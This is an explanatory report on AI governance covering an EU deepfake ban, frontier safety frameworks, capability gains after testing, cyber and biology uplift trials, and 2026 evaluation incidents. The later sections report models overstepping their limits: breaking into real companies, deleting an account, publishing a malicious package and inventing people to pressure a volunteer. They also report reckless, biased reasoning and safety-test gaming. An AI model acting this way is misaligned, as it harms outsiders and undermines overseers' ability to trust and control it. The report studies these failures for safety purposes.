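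The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make sexual deepfakes, as an undressing app is. A provider also breaks the law if sexual deepfakes are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or capabilities, the system can produce them without significant modification, and it lacks adequate safeguards. A product like Grok, as it worked in early January, would very probably meet this second test. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses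 a system in order to make such images.

The second test depends on the model's training and capabilities, although the rule applies to a system. It should encourage developers to filter, because a product that can make these images only after substantial retraining appears to fall outside the ban. How the ban applies is less clear when a user attaches a ready-made adapter, which greatly changes the product's behaviour but may only require downloading a small file.

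Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital-rights group, points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover banned systems. Alexandersson thinks it is not obvious that sharing bare weights counts as supplying such a system, but says that anyone who trains and shares an undressing adapter does supply one. The second claim is doubtful on a literal reading, because an adapter is part of a model and, under the Act, a model alone is not a system. A court could still reach Alexandersson's conclusion by considering the adapter's purpose, and the Commission could address the point in its guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

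Alexandersson also expects companies to block too much, since a tool cannot detect whether the person in a photo consented. Few companies will want to verify explicit consent for each picture, so for most products the EU has in effect chosen the blanket refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor defended in their footnote.

Alexandersson expects police and prosecutors to rely mainly on national criminal law for images that people make at home. The 2024 Act's definition of a deployer also supports this expectation, because it excludes personal, non-professional use. Authorities will usually learn of such images only when someone shares them or a victim complains.

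Enforcing the ban against websites may take a while. On the ban's first day, the European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading. A day later, NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites. One day is too short to judge a law, but Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside Europe, and Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help much unless regulators vigorously enforce existing rules.

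## Company safety frameworks and capability added after testing

Lawmakers could write rules about sexual deepfakes because they already knew the victims, the apps and the kind of image they wanted to ban. No pandemic has ever been started with an AI model's help, so they have no such record to work from. The companies that train the most capable models have therefore had to decide in advance how much help would be too much, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework for doing so. The process starts with a test of the model, but most of the safeguards that follow are in the system around it.

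### From a test to a safeguard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each cover a few severe dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, they set a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make the danger seriously worse. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. Anthropic distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

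The company tests a new model against these thresholds before release. Testers often switch off the filters or use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. If the company finds that the model reaches a threshold, or cannot rule that out, it is supposed to have suitable safeguards ready before customers get the model.

The safeguards in company safety frameworks include filters, account monitoring, access limits and weight security. Access limits reserve the riskiest kinds of help for customers the company has checked. Weight security makes the model's parameters harder to steal. The other three safeguards depend on it because they protect only the copies that the company hosts.

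Refusal training changes the model's weights. When OpenAI tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, 20 attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time, though real attempts are not independent. An account that makes 20 attempts is much easier to notice than one that makes a single attempt, so refusals and monitoring work better together. OpenAI also has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

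### A biological-risk decision in July 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI is treating all three as High in biological and chemical risk and in cybersecurity, but not in AI self-improvement.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice (someone with only a basic technical background) make a known biological threat. This threshold concerns a person using a model, but most of the tests a company can run before launch involve the model alone, such as asking it about laboratory protocols or why an experiment failed. The company then has to judge whether a model that answers well would help a novice succeed.

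OpenAI has dealt with this uncertainty by acting early. It first used the High label for biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run software. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. When it says it is "treating" GPT-5.6 as High, it may be taking the same precaution.

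The High label requires safeguards but doesn't specify which ones. In OpenAI's 2025 design, a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked them for dangerous content. For GPT-5.6, the company says it adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities, so Sol and Luna share a label but may have different safeguards. That is reasonable if Luna is less capable, but an outsider can't tell from the label alone how well OpenAI guards either model.

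This arrangement suits the nerve agent example, because a furniture retailer with no chemists couldn't properly test an LLM for dangerous knowledge. It also makes sense to test an LLM once instead of repeating the work for every shop that rents it.

The weakness is that OpenAI tested the models with the tools and methods it had in July, and someone may find a better way to use the models in October.

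### Gains that come after the base model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that this weakness is growing. Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. A large developer has an interest in sharing responsibility with the companies that build on its models. But the merit of the paper's main point does not depend on who makes it, and the paper does not ask anyone to drop model tests.

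A "non-model gain" is a capability improvement that comes from neither pre-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, nor the standard post-training that turns it into a useful assistant. Such gains can cause what Goemans and colleagues call elicitation failure, in which the developer never finds out what people can get its model to do. They write that model-level governance can also fail if a developer finds a dangerous capability but cannot contain it, or if the harm from missing a capability increases.

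The term "non-model" is a little misleading, because Goemans and colleagues include fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, which changes or adds weights. The retailer's adapter would therefore count as a non-model gain, although it is part of the model under Sun and colleagues' definition. The important distinction for a safety framework is between what the developer tested and what somebody added later.

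**Inference gain** comes from giving a model more computing power while it works on a task. It can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and combine them. Extra computation did little for early LLMs, but reinforcement learning has made newer ones much better at using it. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when researchers used a new method for applying extra computation. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

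Repeated attempts show why this can matter so much. If a model has a probability *q* of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success (*q* = 1%), a tester who tries once will almost certainly see a failure, but an attacker who tries 70 times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

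Seventy attempts need not be expensive. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost about as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the cheaper model has some chance of success and the attacker can tell when it has succeeded. Hackers know when they have got into a network, but someone with 70 different protocols for growing a virus would have to try them in a laboratory. Inference gains of this sort are therefore a greater concern for cybersecurity than for biosecurity.

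**Systems gain** comes from tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds, including setups where several copies of a model work together. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected an LLM to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first LLM agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for espionage.

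Building a scaffold takes some expertise, but it costs very little compared with training a leading model, and anyone can copy the design once it is public. Goemans and colleagues also think that complex scaffolds may add more capability as the models inside them improve. But they accept that most products built on an LLM don't make it more dangerous. The furniture chatbot's database and refund tool, for example, wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

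Testers already try to account for scaffolds. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports the success rate for whichever scaffold worked best. A "model" test is therefore partly a test of a system the testers built. The remaining danger is that thousands of outsiders, with months to experiment, will find a better scaffold than a few testers found in the weeks before launch.

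**Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, secret expertise or military hardware. For instance, a government could give a model its list of undisclosed software flaws. The developer cannot test this combination, and the government may not want to describe the results. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That improvement was on particular tasks, so it doesn't show that secret data would make a model a thousand times as dangerous. They admit that asset gains are hard to estimate. Few organisations hold such assets, so this is a much narrower problem than a scaffold that anyone can download.

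They expect three more complications in future. A model in a robot could cause physical accidents, a model that keeps learning could lose the effects of its safety training, and large numbers of AI agents could fail together in ways that testing a single model would not reveal.

### Tests with a budget and four alternatives

Developers can fix some of this while still testing models. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers stop trying to find the most a model could ever do, which is becoming hard, and instead ask what someone with given resources could get from it in a given time. For example, a company might test what a criminal with $10,000 and a month could achieve with the model. Developers could also work with outside testers, watch public forums for new scaffolds, retest models already in use and try to forecast how much later methods will improve them.

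They then consider four kinds of governance beyond the model:

| Approach | Who would act | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System governance | Companies whose products are much more capable than the model inside | Testing a new coding agent for dangerous capabilities | Finding these companies among many ordinary ones |
| Entity governance | The organisation as a whole | Extra internal review before a model gets more time to reason | Little hold over open-weight models; may become box-ticking |
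| Agent governance | Those who run AI agents or deal with them | Identifiers for agents and limits on what they can access | Attackers have little reason to identify their agents |
| Cloud governance | Companies that rent out computing power | Checks on customers and alerts for unusual activity | Privacy, cost and cooperation between providers |

System governance fits the examples best. If a company turns an ordinary LLM into an excellent hacking agent, it knows more about the agent than the LLM's developer does and can test it before selling it. Goemans and colleagues would leave most other products to existing law, so a furniture shop wouldn't have to assess the risk of cyberwar. But system governance does little about a criminal group that builds a scaffold only for its own use.

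Cloud governance is meant to cover people who run models on rented computers, where the model's developer can't see them. A cloud provider could check who its customers are, scan some activity for misuse, or look for unexpected surges in computing. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that scanning content may conflict with privacy law and contracts, and that monitoring on the necessary scale might not be commercially viable. They think the methods are more promising in combination. For example, a surge in computing together with a warning from a classifier might justify looking at specific logs, unless the customer is a verified user with a legitimate purpose.

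They also want societies to become more resilient, much as Kapoor and Narayanan do. One of their examples is the American government's plan to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. Screening works regardless of which model, scaffold or dataset a buyer used.

Goemans and colleagues answer two objections, one of which is that the base model still limits what a scaffold or extra computation can achieve. Big Sleep and other famous examples used models at or near the frontier, so on this view the developers of those models remain the best people to regulate. Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains make dangerous capabilities available to more people, even if the most advanced capabilities stay at the frontier. The reply is good on the number of attackers, but in making it they concede that the model sets the upper limit on capability.

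The other objection is that the alternatives are premature, and that governments would spread their efforts too thinly by pursuing all of them. Goemans and colleagues reply that it would be imprudent to wait until model-level governance has plainly failed. Their reply justifies researching the alternatives now, but it gives less guidance on which to fund, since they don't estimate how much any of them would reduce risk.

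### Three models on one network

Six months later, a British cyber test produced evidence on how much the model itself matters. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Each model tries to break into the network without human help.

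The AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, was a weakly defended network with a deliberate way in. The institute estimated that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. Zero Energy took five months to build and had no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

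| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute also said that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this on its ranges before.

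According to the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), all three models were tested on the same network with their cyber safeguards disabled. Refusals and filters therefore don't explain why Sol failed.

The comparison is imperfect. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes the institute's warning that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. These are inference and systems gains, and the test cannot show how much of the gap they would have closed. A useful follow-up would give Sol several times the budget and the best scaffold anyone could design for it. Until then, the result shows that a newer model can make an enormous difference, but it doesn't rule out that a better scaffold could have done the same for Sol.

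A moderate improvement can also look like a sudden jump when an attack has many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model must get every one right. At 90% reliability per step, it completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 99%, it completes the attack about 72% of the time. This is only a rough picture because real models can recover from mistakes, but it applies to improvements from any source, such as better training or a scaffold that checks the model's work.

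The tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* support this reading because they cover many separate challenges instead of one network. GPT-6 Astra's success rate at breaking into real software and hardware was 63% on easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol; 30% on medium ones, compared with 15%; and 39% on hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. Astra, the newer model, was between two and four and a half times as successful as Sol, which is a large improvement but smaller than going from no successes to no failures.

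The two sets of tests favour the objection that Goemans and colleagues tried to answer. In 2026, a new model from one developer made a very large difference within a few months, at least for hacking, and a government that watched only scaffolds and cloud providers would have missed it. But the tests also support Goemans and colleagues on method. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped after one day would have recorded at least half of its successful runs as failures.

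The low cost weakens the part of cloud governance that relies on spotting unusual amounts of computing. Such monitoring helps only if attacks need unusual amounts, and a $168 bill would not attract attention. An attacker who targeted hundreds of companies would spend more, but many honest customers also spend more than $168.

The Decoder's report puts open-weight models about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a lag of months. If the same lag applied to Zero Energy, people could download a model with this ability around the middle of 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards would not apply to anyone who used it. The lag might be different on a harder range.

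### What the network test left out

The institute's result doesn't mean a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into any company. According to Thesis9, Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting in. The institute plans separate tests of breaking into a network and moving around inside it.

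These limits affect the comparison with real attacks more than the comparison between models. The institute described the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more, so not all of the limits make the result look too alarming.

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts may still fail sometimes. A model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would produce such a streak about one time in 20. But the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to a company deciding whether the model is dangerous.

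The test bears directly on OpenAI's framework, under which OpenAI had rated Sol as High for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The institute considered its result evidence for the second condition. Because either condition is enough, a model can fail Irregular's Elite challenges and still be rated Critical.

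OpenAI responded to the Critical rating mostly at the level of the system. It released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help, and it offers a more permissive version to a smaller group of approved security specialists, whom it continues to monitor as they use it. These specialists can get help that an anonymous customer cannot, though both may be using nearly the same model. The institute's result shows how much now depends on these safeguards, but the institute did not test how well they work.

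### Three layers of evaluation

A cyber range has no human user, so it cannot show what people can do with a model. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this problem in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (October 2023), which proposed three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers what an AI system produces, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society.

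A capability test would count how often a chatbot gives wrong answers about an election. A human interaction test would measure whether people believe those answers, and a systemic test might measure turnout or trust in elections. A chatbot could do badly on the capability test but have little effect on beliefs, turnout or trust because nobody relies on it. Or, like the gas-leak predictor on the hydrogen ships, it could be so reliable that people stopped checking it.

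Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations were in the capability layer. They assigned the main responsibility for that layer to model developers, for human interaction to companies that build applications, and for wider effects to governments and other outsiders. This division follows what each party can observe. It works less well for bioweapons, because no company will build an application for novice terrorists and study how they use it, so researchers have had to create the situation artificially.

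*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks, which included answering questions and writing code. Some novices had LLMs and others had only the internet. Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds. These novices often did about as well as human experts or better. On a test of long answers about virology, however, novices had similar scores with and without LLMs.

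Making anything takes more than answering questions. A person also has to handle cells without contaminating them, choose the right materials and notice when something has gone wrong.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either LLMs and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

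Their five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who checked the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

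Participants in the LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. The trial therefore measured what the models could contribute if safeguards did not block them, as the institute's hacking test did.

| Result | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
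| Same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

LLMs made no significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks, which was the main result. They seem to have helped with growing cells, though the difference in success across the whole group narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group succeeded at this about six days earlier. LLM users also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with LLMs than without.

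The models were least useful when participants needed exact details. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would have had trouble noticing. LLM users asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from a description.

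A capability test would have given a different impression, since leading LLMs already beat experts on some tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The novices had access to that knowledge but still mostly failed. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that laboratory work is a serious obstacle, and for the broader claim that a model's test score isn't enough to determine how much harm people could do with it.

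Too few novices in either group finished for the trial to rule out an effect from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

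Five people (6.6%) completed the core tasks without an LLM, and that rate is the baseline for measuring an LLM's marginal risk. But the five had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or connect the tasks into one project, so the rate is weak evidence of how many untrained people could make a virus on their own.

A real attacker could be more successful than the participants, because they might already have some training, work for longer than eight weeks or be better at using LLMs. About 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, which a model needs to assess their cells. However, people who used LLMs more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so encouraging participants to ask more questions might not have helped much.

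Hong and colleagues warn against applying their result to newer models or to LLMs with additional tools. Since the trial, specialised systems such as Biomni Lab have become better at analysing genetic sequences and writing protocols, the tasks on which the general-purpose models had given participants poor help. Goemans and colleagues would call this a systems gain, and it could help a novice even if the underlying LLM had not improved since 2025.

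The trial's age is also a problem for company frameworks. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, with only about two weeks left, and the results came out in February 2026. When OpenAI classified GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the trial's models were about a year old. Running an eight-week laboratory trial on every new model would slow a company's releases considerably, so it still has to guess from test scores what a novice could do. Occasional larger trials could show how accurate those guesses are, particularly if researchers gave some participants the best available tools and others only a chatbot.

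## The 2026 cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

Developers test a model's hacking ability on simulated networks so that the tests harm nobody. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real companies during such tests. Nobody had asked them to, so this was not misuse. Either the models were misaligned or the testers had built the tests badly, and a rule that addresses one of these problems may do little about the other.

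### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, and in September it published a much longer analysis.

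All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The security firm Irregular built the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, and each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

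Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information on its assigned target, so it looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package for the fictional company's staff to install. It spent most of the session trying to open an account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a database belonging to the company that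 owned it.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into another company's system, which it mistook for another contestant's target, and stopped when it recognised the company's name.

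The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work, and it tried seven more times. During the test, it also got into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

### The same mistake at Meta and Google

Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company after Irregular accidentally left the model connected to the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet.

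Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real one, and that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. Google had known about the incidents since July. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) says Google saw no need to tell the public because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped by itself.

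OpenAI also reported a case at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face break-in, so one testing firm's mistakes affected four developers. These cases involved different models in a shared test environment, whereas rules for models are most attractive when many products share one model. Irregular could protect outsiders from all four developers' models by fixing its setup, which it says it has done.

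### Two readings of the same runs

In July, Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. This was a reasonable first reading, because Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and had said that nothing they could reach was real. People who build such exercises also often add realistic details. A human contestant could have made the same mistake, at least for the first hour.

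In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. Besides the open connection, it now blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

In one experiment, Anthropic took each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way.

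This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies did not have the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that assurance would reasonably need more convincing. But Mythos 5 had a great deal of evidence. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each clue is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent clues would move the odds from 1:99 to 128:99 in favor of the real internet. The actual clues were not independent, since a good enough replica would produce all of them, so it might take many more than seven. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

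Mythos 5 could have assessed the evidence well and still been reckless, because a 5% chance of attacking strangers is far too high to accept for an exercise. Mythos 5 gave that estimate when Anthropic replayed part of the run and asked how likely it was that the target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%.

Anthropic also edited the records and let the models continue from there. It added signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the network might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only after an explicit message that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in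 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, so further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

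These replays start from records that already contain bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages. The replays still make it hard to attribute everything to the open connection. It explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why Mythos 5 continued when Gemini stopped in a similar test. The internal research model also stopped, but that may have been chance, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of Anthropic's replays of that moment.

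### What would have prevented each incident

Sealing the test environment would have prevented every one of the incidents at Irregular. For Anthropic's four, other corrections might also have worked:

| Model | Another correction that might have worked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A clear statement of which systems were off-limits | The operator's note stopped it in every replay |
| Mythos 5 | A live monitor that could end the run | Anthropic's new monitors reliably catch this behaviour |
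| Internal research model | Permission to give up | It gave up in every replay soon after losing its target |
| Early Opus 4.6 | A working command to give up | It tried to give up eight times |

Telling Mythos 5 the limits would have been less reliable. The model stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder just before a harmful action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run could therefore lose much of its effect.

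Live monitoring was an obvious precaution. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who was surprised that the developers had not been monitoring their models in real time. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other firms.

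Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model as it works. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The new wording is sensible because a claim about the connection can be false, as it was here, whereas an instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network.

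Sealing the environment would not have prevented OpenAI's case, because the models broke out of a sealed one. In a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sealing was not an option because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

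In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. Mistakes in the test contributed here too, because some prompts wrongly implied that the task was impossible within its limits. But in other runs Mythos 5 behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

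Future incidents are more likely to resemble AISI's than Irregular's, because an agent needs access to the outside world to do tasks like booking travel or repairing software. Its operator can limit what it can access and monitor what it does, but some protection has to come from how the model behaves when its instructions don't cover a situation.

### Whether good conduct travels with the model

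If training could reliably give a model good judgement, every product built on it would benefit. There is some evidence that training choices have effects this broad. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of trying to get around the obstacle, and one without them. It chose the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and Anthropic thought the exercises might make the model lazy. It now calls this choice a mistake.

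In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through its training and continued training it with more of these exercises. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. The exercises therefore seem to have helped, and only Anthropic could have added them, not Irregular or AISI.

Bad conduct learned in training can also spread to other situations. Anthropic trained another model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn rewards. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model attacked the website in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released Claude models did. To please a grader, the cheating model also gave advice on making bioweapons.

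In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic looked for training that would have the opposite effect. They trained older Claude models on different kinds of material and then tested them on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people facing their own dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to nearly zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting under pressure. Stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits.

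The last result matters to regulators because it means a developer can improve a model's score on a known safety test without making the model behave better elsewhere. A developer could do this without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic has now added scenarios based on the 2026 incidents to its standard tests. Those scenarios will become less informative if Anthropic also trains models on similar cases.

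In simulated hacking exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.6 did so in 21%, so the models did not improve steadily from one generation to the next. The setting also made a large difference. With the same weights, Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises but almost never tried to leave its test environment during ordinary programming tasks.

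The newer models' figures are hard to interpret because the models did harm in the hacking exercises only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Recognising a test could also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through better training or because they recognised the test.

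In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, which found that some kinds of training carry over and one doesn't. Developers can make good conduct more likely wherever people use the model, which is a strong reason to regulate training. But developers can't yet promise that a model that behaved well in one setting will do so in another, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about judging safety from the model alone.

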